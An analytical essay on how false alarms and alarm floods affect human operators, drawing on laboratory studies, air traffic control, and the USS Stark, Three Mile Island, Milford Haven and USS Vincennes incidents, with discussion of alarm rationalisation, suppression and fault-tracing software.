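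Getty and colleagues also found that the participants' strategies were close to optimal for the payments offered. Their slowness was a sensible allocation of effort, so it is hard to correct by telling people to pay attention. It can still be disastrous on a ship, where routine work brings operators rewards every day but an attack may never come during their careers.

### Answering only some of the alarms

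False alarms affect response time and also lead people to leave some alarms unanswered. If an operator can't tell true alarms from false ones, the best policy is to answer either all of them or none, depending on the predictive value and on how bad each kind of error is. Researchers call this extreme responding. Most people use probability matching instead, so if they think 75% of alarms are true, they answer about 75% of them.

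In a 1995 experiment that Manzey and colleagues describe, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton used alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. Most participants answered alarms at roughly the rate the alarms were true. Only about 10% answered every alarm in the 75% condition or none in the 25% condition.

The next table shows what matching costs if the operator picks alarms at random and both errors are equally bad.

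| Alarms that are true | Correct decisions, best policy | Correct decisions, matching | True alarms ignored when matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 75% | 62.5% | 25% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 25% | 75% | 62.5% | 75% |
| 10% | 90% | 82% | 90% |

The losses grow if a missed threat is worse than a wasted response. Suppose it is ten times as bad and 25% of alarms are true. Answering every alarm produces an average loss of 0.75 wasted responses per alarm. Matching, which means answering only 25% of alarms, produces a loss equivalent to about 2.06 wasted responses per alarm, nearly three times as much, because it leaves three-quarters of the real threats unanswered.

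Raw data lets the operator check an alarm before deciding whether to answer or ignore it. If a check always gives the right answer, it is worthwhile when it causes a smaller loss than the operator would expect from either answering or ignoring the alarm unchecked. With the same figures, the check must cause less than 0.75 of the loss from a wasted response.

Manzey and colleagues tested this in four experiments with 256 participants. When participants could not check the raw data and half or fewer of the alarms were true, most adopted one of two strategies, both of which left many alarms unanswered. When they could check the data, the cry-wolf effect was much smaller, even though checking took time away from another task. Making the check more laborious did not change this result, but adding a further task did. The effect of the added task is the more worrying finding for a warship. The crew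 in the combat information centre, where they assemble sensor data and direct weapons, have plenty of raw data but are busiest when an attack is most likely.

### When an aid stops helping

People may also keep depending on an aid so unreliable that they would perform better if they ignored it. In 2007 Wickens and Dixon pooled earlier experiments to find how reliable a diagnostic aid must be before it improves people's performance. Wickens and Colcombe put the threshold at around 75% correct, or a d′ of 1.35. In a similar 2013 analysis cited by Ruskin and colleagues, Rein and others put it at 67% and cautioned that no single figure would suit every kind of work.

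These percentages are easy to misuse because they count all of the aid's decisions, including decisions not to alert. Where one contact in 1,000 is a threat, a device that never alerts is 99.9% correct. The warship's detector is 99% correct, far above either threshold, yet 91% of its alerts are false. The d′ figure avoids this problem, but an aid with an excellent d′ can still produce a cry-wolf effect, because the operator experiences its predictive value, the share of alerts that are true.

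### Air traffic controllers

Air traffic control ought to show the cry-wolf effect clearly. Its computers warn controllers when two aircraft are on conflicting paths or when one is too low, and many of the warnings need no response. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated the share of these nuisance alerts at American facilities:

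| Alert | Centres handling cruising aircraft | Facilities near airports |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict between two aircraft | 62% | 44% |
| Aircraft too low | 91% | 61% |

The estimates of nuisance alerts were based partly on how often and when controllers responded. This makes neglect harder to study, because a true alert that a controller wrongly ignored could look like a nuisance alert.

Wickens, Rice and colleagues examined the radar tracks around 497 real-world conflict alerts in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009) and found that 47% were false. Facilities with more false alerts did not have more late or missing responses to true ones, and aircraft there did not come too close more often. Controllers often acted before the alert sounded. In *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (2009), the same group accepted that false alarms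 cause neglect in health care and systems monitoring, so the result seems to reflect something about controllers' work.

One difference is that controllers are already watching the aircraft. They treat the alert as a backup to their own judgement and can check it at a glance. They also know many of the reasons for a needless alert. Ruskin and colleagues give the example of two aircraft turning towards parallel runways. For a moment the aircraft point at each other and the computer predicts a collision, although both will keep turning and stay safely apart.

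The result is also less surprising given that Getty's participants still responded quickly when only 39% of alerts were true. Here 47% were false, so 53% were true. The study therefore provides little evidence about how controllers would treat alerts that are almost always false. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024) reports such alerts in West African upper airspace, where expert reviewers judged 313 of 315 conflict alerts over 11 months to be false.

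Controllers consider more than an alert's predictive value. Ruskin and colleagues cite research showing that controllers answer low-altitude warnings faster than conflict alerts, although Friedman-Berg's team found that more of the altitude warnings were unnecessary. Controllers regard the altitude warnings as more urgent. If they judge the danger correctly, they are right to accept a lower predictive value when the possible outcome is worse.

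### False alarms that make sense

Lees and Lee (2007), in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, tested whether it matters if people can see why an alarm went off. They put 64 people in a driving simulator, in four groups of 16. One group had a perfectly accurate collision warning and one had none. The other two each received 17 alarms, of which five (29%) accompanied a real danger. One of these groups received the 12 needless alarms during events that looked as if they might become dangerous, such as a vehicle parking ahead, while the other received them at random.

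The random alarms reduced drivers' trust and their compliance with later warnings, while the understandable ones increased both. Under signal detection theory, all 12 would be false alarms and the two systems would have the same predictive value, so the theory leaves out whether drivers can understand an alarm's cause, which affects their behaviour. An alarm for a parking car shows the driver that the sensor works and what sets it off, whereas a random alarm suggests that the sensor is broken.

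The groups were small, and drivers heard far more alarms than they would on a real road, where a field test recorded about one warning per 100 miles. Still, the result suggests that in air defence, an alert for an airliner that really is descending towards the ship may do less harm to compliance than one caused by a software fault, even if neither aircraft is a threat. But crews can fully understand a warning and still learn to expect no threat when it appears.

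### USS Stark, 1987

On 17 May 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War, an Iraqi fighter hit USS Stark, an American frigate patrolling the Persian Gulf, with two Exocet anti-ship missiles. The attack killed 37 of her crew. The main source is Rear Admiral Grant Sharp's investigation, which the Department of the Navy (2018) makes available in censored form. An account published by the U.S. Naval Institute, a naval officers' association, adds details about the ship's electronic sensors.

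An American radar aircraft began reporting the fighter more than an hour before the attack. The destroyer Coontz relayed the fighter's position and repeatedly described it as flying a "ship attack profile". Stark's captain told his tactical action officer, who ran the combat information centre in his absence, to watch the fighter closely.

| Time | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 21:02 | Fighter due to pass within 4 nautical miles; its radar briefly locks on to the ship | None recorded |
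| 21:03 | Fighter at 43 miles; radar operator asks to send the standard radio warning | Officer replies, "No, wait" |
| 21:05 | Fighter turns towards the ship at 32.5 miles | Nobody notices |
| 21:07 | First missile launched; lookout sees a bright light on the horizon | Lookout's report treats it as a surface contact; officer notices the turn and sends for the captain |
| 21:08 | Second missile launched; fighter's radar locks on again | Two radio warnings; a sailor goes to arm the decoy launchers |
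| 21:09 | Lookout calls "missile inbound" | Call reaches the combat information centre but not the officer; first missile hits |

The ship never fired a weapon. Its Phalanx gun, which can shoot down missiles automatically, stayed in stand-by, and the gun's operator had left the room. According to a Pentagon account quoted by the Los Angeles Times (1987), the crew had also judged one of the fighter's radar signals to be in search mode, not the mode used for launching a missile.

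The officers' reaction to the reports resembles a cry-wolf effect. Iraqi aircraft had flown 330 such missions in nine months and struck 40 ships, but had never attacked an American warship, though they flew over American ships every day. Coontz's reports were accurate and Stark's officers understood them, but if taken as warnings of an attack on Stark, all earlier reports of this kind had been false alarms. The Department of the Navy's report found that the watch assumed the fighter would fly harmlessly past and began collecting data for the paperwork they would have to submit afterwards.

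A low probability of attack could justify holding fire, but it hardly justified delaying a radio warning with "No, wait". A warning takes almost no effort, and the reply would have been a useful check. Coontz's crew knew the same history of harmless flights, but when they met an Iraqi fighter three days earlier, they radioed it at 39 miles, turned the ship to bring its weapons to bear, put a missile on the launcher and armed the decoys. Briefers had also told Stark's captain before he entered the Gulf that an indiscriminate attack was a significant danger.

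### The alarm that Stark's operator switched off

Stark also carried an SLQ-32, a receiver that detects the radar signals of aircraft and missiles. GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, described it as the Navy's primary electronic warfare system for protecting ships against missiles. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the main operator had turned off its audible alarm for incoming missiles. He later said that the alarm went off too easily and distracted him from analysing other signals. The Navy's censored report does not mention the alarm, so this rests on one published account, which relays the operator's own explanation.

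His choice fits the laboratory results. The alarm distracted him every time it sounded, and he could look for missiles himself on a screen. But it is unclear whether the alarm would have saved anyone. It depended on the receiver identifying the Exocets, and neither of the receiver's two operators saw a missile warning on the screen. The U.S. Naval Institute suggests that the software describing the missile's signal may have been faulty or out of date, in which case the alarm would not have sounded even if it had been switched on.

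The Los Angeles Times' *Stark Skipper May Be Court-Martialed* cites a separate report by Rear Admiral David Rogers that a radar warning device aboard detected something about a minute before the first hit. This may have been the fighter's second lock-on, which the operator heard anyway. A minute was enough time to arm the launchers for chaff, the clouds of metal strips that decoy a missile's radar, since a sailor needed about 45 seconds to do so. The U.S. Naval Institute judged that chaff might have worked even at a very late stage.

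Sharp blamed the command. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*, he reported that the ship's combat system could have defended her if the crew had used it properly. The captain admitted deficiencies in the watch but said that the radars and electronics "did not function as advertised", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Stark’s Skipper Blames Faulty Radar*. Even by the captain's account, the officers had a radar track and an hour of warnings before the first launch. Silencing the alarm may have deprived the ship of a last chance to launch decoys, but it was probably a minor cause of the hits.

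### Making the neglected alert louder

One response to an accident like this is to make the alert harder to ignore. Ruskin and colleagues suggest vibrating devices, signals that reach several senses at once, and spoken warnings for the most urgent alarms, which they say have shortened response times outside aviation. These can help when people fail to notice an alert. In a sunlit control tower, for instance, a controller may not see a warning light.

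Louder or more conspicuous alerts won't help much if the operator noticed the original alert and had good reason to doubt it. If 91% of low-altitude warnings need no action, adding a spoken warning doesn't change that percentage. Controllers may respond faster at first, but each needless warning now interrupts them more, which eventually gives them more reason to delay responding or switch the alarm off. Once an operator switches it off, its hit rate falls to zero, while colleagues who don't know may still take its silence as a sign that all is well. If designers respond to the next missed alert with an even louder one, the same thing can happen again. The operator aboard USS Stark complained that his alarm went off too easily and distracted him, and more volume would have made the distraction worse.

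Designers can break this cycle by removing needless alerts or by showing how likely each alert is to be true. Ruskin and colleagues point out that American air traffic systems gave controllers no way to mark a conflict as already seen and dealt with. If they could, the computer could hold back the alert while it kept monitoring the two aircraft. Controllers would then get fewer alerts, and a larger share of them would need a response.

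## Alarm floods in control rooms: Three Mile Island and Milford Haven

True alarms can also overwhelm an operator if enough of them sound together. Engineers in refineries, chemical works and power stations call it an alarm flood when alarms arrive faster than the operator can read and act on them. IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, gives more than ten alarms in ten minutes as an example. According to the trade magazine Chemical Engineering, poorly performing alarm systems often peak at more than 250 in ten minutes.

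### How one fault sets off many alarms

Most plant alarms monitor a single measurement, such as the pressure in a vessel, and sound when it crosses a fixed limit. But pipes connect the equipment, so one failure changes many measurements. If the pump that supplies cooling water to a chemical reactor stops, the flow of water drops, the reactor's temperature and pressure rise, a relief valve opens, and the units downstream begin to run short of material. Each change can set off an alarm. All of these alarms are correct, but only the one for the stopped pump indicates the cause.

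Automatic protection adds to an alarm flood. In *OperAItor* (2026), a project in which language models run a simulated chemical process, the process reaches its alarm limits before the limits at which protective devices act. An uncorrected fault may therefore produce an alarm, then an automatic intervention, and finally a plant stop. Acknowledging an alarm does not change the process.

A measurement that hovers at its limit can set off the same alarm again and again, which engineers call chattering. Engineers usually fix this by making the alarm clear at a lower value than the one that triggers it. If a high-level alarm sounds at 80% and clears only below 78%, small ripples around 80% no longer repeat it. This removes repeats but doesn't reduce the many different alarms that follow one fault.

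After the first few alarms, the operator knows that something is wrong and needs to find out what. Suppose 100 alarms have sounded, of which 97 follow any emergency shutdown and three occur only if a valve has also stuck open. The 97 are equally likely whether or not the valve has stuck (a likelihood ratio of 1), so they can't help him determine whether it has. If he has time to read ten alarms, picked at random, he has a 27% chance of reading at least one of the three that matter. A good operator would choose better, but he would need some idea of the fault to know which alarms to look for.

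### Three Mile Island, 1979

On 28 March 1979, equipment failures led to an emergency shutdown of the second reactor at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. Pressure in the cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened as designed but failed to close when the pressure fell. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours, according to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island.

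Emergency pumps came on automatically to replace the water. But the operators had learned to keep a specified water level in the pressurizer, the tank that controls the system's pressure, and they feared the system was filling completely. They cut the emergency flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100, which left much of the reactor core uncovered for long periods. The Commission concluded that the full flow would have prevented core damage even with the valve stuck open.

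More than 100 alarms sounded in the first few minutes, and the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. Craig Faust, an operator on duty, later told the Commission that he would have liked to throw away the alarm panel because it "wasn't giving us any useful information", according to *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, an account by the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert. The firm that designed the control room had recognised the danger of too many alarms but never resolved it. An operator had also complained about the control room after an incident in April 1978, but the utility took no corrective action.

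At Three Mile Island, a computer printed the alarms as a list, which should have helped the operators work out what had happened first. But the printer couldn't keep up, and at one point it jammed. An official task force put the delay at 161 minutes. Malone, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (1980), in *Human Factors Evaluation of Control Room Design and Operator Performance*, took the first 150 minutes as the period in which the accident developed to the point of uncovering the core, so a line printed that late would have reached the operators after the period had ended.

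Malone and colleagues, working for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, found that the alarm panel's warning lights had no colour coding and no order of priority, so they gave operators little help in setting priorities. A short operator standing at the front panels could not see 503 of the 1,900 displays on the vertical panels behind them. Operators had made 800 changes to the labels on controls and displays, which suggests that they had been struggling to use the control room long before the accident.

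### The relief-valve light

The control room's indicator light for the relief valve showed that the control system had sent a signal to close it, but nothing measured whether it had closed. The operators took the light to mean that the valve had closed, and did not heed other indications of a leak.

Once the signal to close had gone out, the light would have looked the same whether the valve closed or stuck open, so it had a likelihood ratio of 1 as evidence of the valve's position. It could have revealed a different fault, a failure of the control system to order the valve to close, and it may have been perfectly reliable for that purpose. The light was easy to read, but it showed the command sent to the valve rather than the valve's position. The plant needed a sensor on the valve or in the pipe beyond it, or at least a label such as "close signal sent".

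The light and the flood probably made each other worse. An operator who believes the valve is shut has no reason to search a hundred alarms for signs that it is open. But the mistake about the water level could evidently happen without Three Mile Island's alarm panel. In September 1977, the same kind of valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, another plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer. Its operators also interfered with the emergency water supply, apparently because they relied on the rising level in the pressurizer. The incident had no serious consequences because they shut a second valve after about 20 minutes, which stopped the leak, and the plant was at only 9% power. The President's Commission also blamed training and procedures, including an emergency procedure for a stuck relief valve that did not explain that the plant would keep losing coolant until somebody closed the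 second valve.

Malone and colleagues attributed the human errors at Three Mile Island to equipment design, presentation of information, procedures and training, rather than to deficiencies in the operators. Only 5% of the operators' training time had been spent on simulators, although the essential skill was diagnosing what was happening in the plant. The study can show that the control room was bad by the standards of the time, but not how long the same crew would have taken to find the leak in a better one.

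### Milford Haven, 1994

An explosion occurred at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994. A lightning storm had disrupted several of the refinery's units that morning. Operators kept one of them running, and for some time pumps sent liquid hydrocarbons into a vessel whose outlet valve was shut. The liquid overflowed into the pipes leading to the refinery's flare, which could not handle it. About five hours after the storm first disrupted the units, one of the pipes broke and released some 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons, which caught fire and exploded. The accident injured 26 people, none of them seriously.

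In the last 10.7 minutes before the explosion, two operators received 275 alarms, or one every 2.3 seconds. If they divided the work equally, each operator received one every 4.7 seconds, about 13 times IChemE's threshold for an alarm flood. They had to recognise and acknowledge each alarm and decide what to do, while also trying to control the plant.

Investigators from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, found that 87% of the refinery unit's 2,040 alarms had a high priority. If the alarms that sounded had the same mix, about 239 of the 275 were high priority. If only 5% had carried that label, the operators would have had about 14 to look at first. An engineer who sets up one alarm at a time can usually imagine a serious outcome if somebody misses it, and giving that alarm a high priority has no immediate drawback. The problem appears when hundreds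 of alarms sound at once and operators can no longer use the label to tell which are most urgent.

According to HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, the control system also misled the operators by indicating that the valve was open when it was shut. At Three Mile Island, the operators had believed that an open valve was shut. In both cases, the operators were relying on one false belief to explain a flood of mostly correct alarms.

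HSE also found that the control panel's graphics gave no overview of the process. An overview comparing the liquid entering the vessel with the liquid leaving it would have shown that the vessel was filling, whatever valve position the display showed. Each alarm covered an individual level, flow or pressure, and the operators had to put these together themselves. HSE also blamed poor maintenance, a plant modification that nobody had assessed properly, and attempts to keep the unit running when the operators should have shut it down. Because the trouble lasted for hours, an overview during the morning might have helped more than fewer alarms in the last eleven minutes.

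### Deciding which alarms should exist

Engineers responded to accidents like these with a procedure called alarm rationalisation. A team goes through the alarms one by one and asks what the operator should do about each, how long he has, and what happens if he misses it. If he doesn't need to do anything, the team removes the alarm. The American standard, ISA's *Management of Alarm Systems for the Process Industries* (2016), known as ISA-18.2, defines an alarm as a signal of a fault or abnormal condition that requires a timely response. The engineering company Siemens (2021) calls this requirement for a response one of the most important rules in alarm management.

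The other main guide is EEMUA 191, from a British association of equipment users, now in its fourth edition as *Alarm Systems* (2024). Both guides are associated with numerical benchmarks. The next table gives typical values from an article hosted by Emerson, which sells control systems. The action limit is the level at which a plant should intervene.

| Measure | Target | Action limit |
|---|---|---|
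| Average alarms per operator per hour | Fewer than 12 | More than 18 |
| Ten-minute periods with more than 10 alarms | Under 1% | Over 5% |
| Alarms with high priority | About 5% | Over 15% |
| Alarms active for more than 24 hours | Fewer than 5 | More than 5 |

These numbers are rules of thumb, which Chemical Engineering says rest largely on the practical experience of companies whose staff sat on the committees. The standards body's blog, ISA Interchange, says that fewer than six alarms an hour is very likely to be acceptable and more than 30 very likely to be too demanding, though it adds that not everyone agrees. The work each alarm requires varies too much for a single rate to fit them all. If a pump stops, the operator restarts it or starts the spare, and can deal with several such alarms in ten minutes. A high level in a tank may have many causes, and Chemical Engineering suggests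 that an operator might manage only a few such alarms in an hour.

An average can also hide a flood. A limit of 12 alarms an hour, averaged over a day, allows 288. If one operator had received all 275 of the last alarms at Milford Haven and only 12 others that day, the total would still have been under the daily limit. The flood would have fallen within two ten-minute periods, or 0.2% of the periods in a week, so an otherwise quiet week would also have met the 1% target. A plant that reports only these figures could meet its targets and still overwhelm its operators with alarms in an emergency.

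Plants can meet the recommended average alarm rates. Of 37 operator consoles surveyed at refineries and petrochemical plants in the early 2000s, about a third averaged less than one alarm per ten minutes in normal running, and about a quarter averaged one or two. Alarm priorities seem harder to control. In a student dissertation on alarm data from two companies, Hills found that the companies assigned high priority five to six times as often as the standard recommends, which would be 25–30% of alarms against a target of 5%.

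These results measure changes in the alarms, but the most important outcomes for a plant are whether operators diagnose faults sooner and have fewer accidents after rationalisation. The Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* warns that organisations struggle to cut alarms while keeping operators aware of the state of the plant, and that the number of alarms is not the only thing that matters. It is reasonable to remove an alarm that requires no action, but the measurement behind it may still help an operator understand a fault. Designers can keep that measurement on a display without an alarm.

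### Hiding the alarms that a fault makes inevitable

Rationalisation reviews alarms one at a time, so it may barely reduce floods. A low-flow alarm that calls for a response on an ordinary day can be useless after a shutdown, when low flow is inevitable. ISA Interchange argues that a one-off review can lower the average alarm rate, but that unless the plant also controls floods, the review doesn't help operators when they most need it.

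The usual method is suppression. When a unit shuts down, the system temporarily hides the alarms that the shutdown is expected to cause. NIH's *Alarm Management* (2022) describes this as showing only the most relevant alarms. In the earlier example, three of 100 alarms revealed a stuck valve. Suppose suppression hides 80 alarms that follow any shutdown, and the operator again reads ten of the remaining 20.

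| Alarms on the display | Alarms that reveal the stuck valve | Chance of reading at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 100, with no suppression | 3 | 27% |
| 20, with correct suppression | 3 | 89% |
| 19, if it also hides one useful alarm | 2 | 79% |
| 17, if it hides all the useful alarms | 0 | 0% |

Even when suppression wrongly hides an alarm, the operator can therefore still be better off than with a full display. But a rule is dangerous if it hides every sign of a particular fault. That could easily happen, because an unusual fault often sets off the same alarms as an ordinary shutdown. For example, pressure normally falls after a reactor shuts down, but falling pressure is also a sign of a leak. A rule that hid the low-pressure alarm for ten minutes after every shutdown would work well after ordinary shutdowns, but it would also hide the alarm when there was a leak.

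Designers can reduce this risk by making the rule more specific. It might hide the low-pressure alarm only while the pressure follows the curve expected after a shutdown, and restore the alarm if the pressure keeps falling. Operators should also be able to see a list of hidden alarms. Instrumentation Tools' *Alarm System Management*, a post on an engineers' forum, states that suppressed alarms must become active again when they matter to the plant's operation.

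Too little adjustment of alarms can also be dangerous. In 2018 a gas-well blowout in Oklahoma killed five workers. According to the consultancy exida, the US Chemical Safety Board listed two alarm problems among the contributing factors: a lack of alarm rationalisation and a lack of state-based alarming, which changes the active alarms and their limits to match what the equipment is doing. The oil and gas industry has also looked to Three Mile Island for guidance. IOGP's *Lessons in alarm management for well operations* (2024) has an appendix on the accident that covers alarm priorities, suppression and better feedback to operators.

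A first-fault indicator marks whichever alarm in a group sounded first. This is useful when one event triggers the others and the sensors respond equally fast. But a slow sensor at the source may react after a faster one further along, or the source may have no alarm. At Three Mile Island, a first-fault indicator would probably have pointed to the failure that caused the shutdown, but the operators had already responded to the shutdown and needed to find a second fault, the stuck valve.

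### Tracing alarms back to their cause

Recent research tries to use software to identify which alarms are consequences of others. *LMT* (2026) learns from written alarm records which kinds of alarm tend to come before others. In its simulated plant, trouble with the incoming feed could lead to alarms in the reactor, the catalyst and the distillation column, and eventually in the recovery and safety systems, where the effects of many faults collected. A display based on these patterns could show the feed alarm first and group the rest beneath it. But the order of alarms does not prove what caused them. The storm at Milford Haven upset several units independently, and software that had learned the normal order might have treated these separate faults as one chain.

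*MATERO-RCA* (2026) begins with causes that pass a statistical test, then adds the fewest further causes needed to explain any remaining alarms. The test's guarantee against false findings doesn't cover these additions, so an operator should have less confidence in them. Adding as few causes as possible makes sense when faults are rare, but the method would not add a stuck valve if an ordinary shutdown could explain every alarm. The operators at Three Mile Island needed to find a second fault of this kind.

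Software can also raise the alarm too late and in the wrong place. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) analysed data from a water-treatment plant where an attacker opened a valve for under seven minutes. The software raised its alarm about six and a half minutes after the attack had ended and pointed to equipment unrelated to the valve. The researchers counted the result as both a missed attack and a false alarm. An operator would have had no record of the attack to check the alarm against, and might have spent the next half hour on the wrong equipment.

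Results from simulated plants may not hold in real ones. In *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, Blakely (2026) tested 11 detectors on a simulated chemical process and on data from a real facility that circulates liquid sodium. Blakely allowed each detector a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. On the simulator, at the second of four severity levels, the classical detectors caught every instance of six of the seven disturbances. Detection rates fell on the real facility's data by amounts that varied with the detector and the disturbance, and the neural networks did worst.

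Even a false alarm rate of 0.1% can produce a lot of alarms if the detector makes decisions often. A detector that makes one every second would produce about 86 false alarms a day, nearly a third of the 288 alarms that an operator can supposedly manage. If it made one every minute, it would produce one or two.

### What carries over to military command

A warship's consoles can flood with alerts for much the same reason as a refinery's. One aircraft changing course may set off alerts for its speed, range and heading, and several stations may then report it. The alerts can all be correct without helping anyone decide whether the aircraft is an attacker or an airliner. Priority labels also lose their value if most contacts carry the highest one. A combat display can show that the ship has issued a command, such as an order to arm a decoy launcher, without showing whether the launcher is ready.

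The engineering remedies transfer less easily. Plant engineers know how the pipes connect and can list in advance what follows when a pump stops, but nobody has an equivalent diagram of an enemy's plans. An attacker may send decoys to cause a flood of alerts, or learn which alerts a ship suppresses during an exercise or a busy period and approach under those conditions. Plants sometimes face adversaries too, as the attacks on the water-treatment plant and Blakely's deliberately designed disturbances illustrate, but most of their faults are accidents that nobody is trying to disguise.

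Plant operators usually have more time as well. The leak at Three Mile Island lasted over two hours and the trouble at Milford Haven about five, whereas Stark's crew had roughly two minutes between the first missile launch and the first hit. A refinery operator who can't diagnose a fault can often shut the unit down, although a reactor still needs cooling after shutdown. A ship's captain may have no equally safe choice, since he could lose the ship if he holds fire or destroy an airliner if he doesn't.

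## USS Vincennes, 1988: how a wrong identification spread through a ship

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 near the Strait of Hormuz, killing everyone aboard, about 290 people. The ship's radar had tracked the Airbus correctly since take-off, and its computers had recorded the plane climbing steadily inside a civil air corridor. But the captain's advisers told him that an Iranian F-14 fighter was descending towards the ship.

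The main source is the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty. Two of his superiors added endorsements that differ on important points. One was General George Crist, head of Central Command, which ran US forces in the region, and the other was Admiral William Crowe, Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Fogarty's team had the ship's data tapes, so it could compare what the crew remembered with what their consoles had displayed. The tapes also recorded most operators' button presses, but not those of the captain and his two closest advisers.

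### Seven minutes

Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that links a powerful radar to computers and missiles. At 06:43 GMT, Vincennes and the frigate USS Elmer Montgomery opened fire on Iranian gunboats. Four minutes later, Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airport. The flight was 27 minutes late, and its route to Dubai passed over the battle.

| Time (GMT) | Distance from ship (nautical miles) | Recorded altitude (feet) | Event |
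|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 | 900 | Radar detects the aircraft; an operator labels it "unknown assumed enemy" |
| 06:49 | 40 | about 4,000 | First radio warning |
| 06:50 | 34 | 6,160 | Report of a military code; "F-14" label appears |
| 06:51 | 29 | 7,000 | Ship tells the task force commander it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away |
| 06:52 | 20 | about 10,000 | Captain holds fire |
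| 06:53 | 16 | 11,230 | Reports of descent follow within about a minute |
| 06:54:05 | about 12 | about 12,400 | Captain turns the firing key |
| 06:54:22 | 10 | 12,950 | First missile leaves the ship |
| 06:54:43 | 8 | 13,500 | First missile hits |

Captain William Rogers had about 3 minutes 40 seconds between first hearing of a possible air threat and deciding to fire. In that time one of his two main guns jammed, and the ship turned so sharply to aim the other that books and loose equipment fell from the desks. He had permission to fire at 20 miles but waited, because the ship's receivers had picked up no fighter radar. He couldn't wait much longer, since some Iranian missiles had a range of 13 miles and his own defences became less effective within 10 miles.

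### What the captain could see and hear

Rogers had divided responsibility for the battle between two officers. One handled the gunboats, and the other, the air adviser, sat on Rogers's left, assessed air threats and spoke to the task force commander by radio. The air adviser depended on three other men. The identification supervisor queried aircraft transponders, the tactical information coordinator reported on the air picture, and the anti-air warfare coordinator should have checked both men's work. Rogers had made his best air-defence officer the air adviser, which left an inexperienced officer as anti-air warfare coordinator.

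Four large screens, each 42 inches square, faced the senior officers. They showed the area from above, with a symbol for each track, which was Aegis's record of one detected object. Operators could label a track with up to 24 characters, but the screens could not show altitude in real time. To find an aircraft's altitude, somebody had to select its track and read a number on a small display at his own console. Rogers was using his screen and console to follow the gunboats, so he depended on what people told him about the aircraft.

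Much of this information came over an internal voice circuit meant for the senior watch. Many other operators had joined it, and the crew struggled to get information across. Listeners could hear how worried a speaker was, but they could not easily tell whether he had just read a number from his console, remembered it or heard it from someone else.

### The fleeting military code

Identification friend or foe (IFF) is a radio query that an aircraft's transponder answers with a code. Civil and military aircraft both use Mode III codes, but only military aircraft use Mode II. At about 06:50, the identification supervisor saw the Mode II code 1100 on his IFF indicator. The ship's intelligence linked that code to Iranian F-14s, and he announced a possible F-14 to all stations.

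Flight 655 never sent this code. Airbus had never delivered an aircraft with Mode II equipment, and the ship's main system recorded only the Mode III code 6760 from the flight. Fogarty traced the mistake to the indicator's range gate, which sets the area from which the indicator accepts replies. The supervisor had selected the aircraft as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The gate did not follow the aircraft automatically, so it stayed near the airport as Flight 655 moved towards the ship. A military aircraft on the ground could then have answered the query, and its reply could have reached the ship because atmospheric layers over the Gulf were carrying radio signals unusually far that day. This is a reconstruction, since nobody identified the aircraft that replied, but it fits the recorded data.

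The supervisor would have seen the same four digits whether the gate was on the Airbus or at the airport. If it had been on the Airbus, a Mode II reply would have been strong evidence of a military aircraft. But the gate was at the airport, so the reply could appear whether an airliner or a fighter was approaching, and its likelihood ratio was about 1.

The information coordinator queried the aircraft again after the announcement and got only a Mode III reply. That result was evidence against an F-14, but he remained convinced that the aircraft was one. Two other men also remembered seeing code 1100. Fogarty noted that the confusion may have come from an Iranian transport aircraft that was sending the Mode I code 11 and took off at almost the moment of the missile launch.

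### The "F-14" label

Task force orders told crews to label every aircraft coming from Iran "unknown assumed enemy", so Flight 655 had a threatening label before anyone examined it. Several men also believed they had heard the ship's signals intelligence room report an F-14 around the time of take-off. The man in that room denied making such a report. Fogarty thought the room probably had made one, but Crist qualified his approval of this opinion by noting the denial. Crist traced the authoritative identification to the supervisor's announcement.

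After that announcement, an operator attached the label "F-14" to the track on the large screen. The air adviser told the task force commander that an F-14 was approaching, and the information coordinator told the aircraft carrier USS Forrestal. The warnings on the military distress frequency also changed, and at 06:51 the operator addressed the aircraft as "Iranian fighter". In the same minute, his colleague on the international distress frequency was still addressing it as "unidentified aircraft".

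The task force commander agreed that Vincennes could fire if she warned the aircraft first. He had no usable live data of his own and relied on Vincennes's identification. His agreement could easily have sounded like a second opinion, but it gave the crew no more evidence of an F-14 than a second alert from the same radar echo would have.

The label on the screen also did not show how weak the evidence for it was. "F-14" would have looked the same if the ship had received the military code continuously for three minutes. An operator could have written "MODE II 1100 ONCE 0650Z", which at 23 characters would have fitted. Anyone reading that would have known what the ship had detected, and might have asked why the code had not reappeared.

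### Evidence for an airliner

The civilian code was only moderate evidence of an airliner, because Iranian military aircraft sometimes used Mode III and followed civil routes. The usual traffic from Bandar Abbas also suggested an airliner, since ten civil flights were due to leave that day, whereas F-14s had flown about one patrol a day from there over the previous eight days. But the battle made a fighter more likely than usual, because Iranian F-4 fighters had taken off from the same airport during fighting with American forces in April.

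The identification supervisor checked the airline timetable when the aircraft first appeared, but Flight 655 was late. Cox (2018), then director of the Navy's history office, adds in *The Fog of War* that the room was dark and that a time-zone difference made the timetable harder to use. Cox also criticises the captain's conduct before the shooting.

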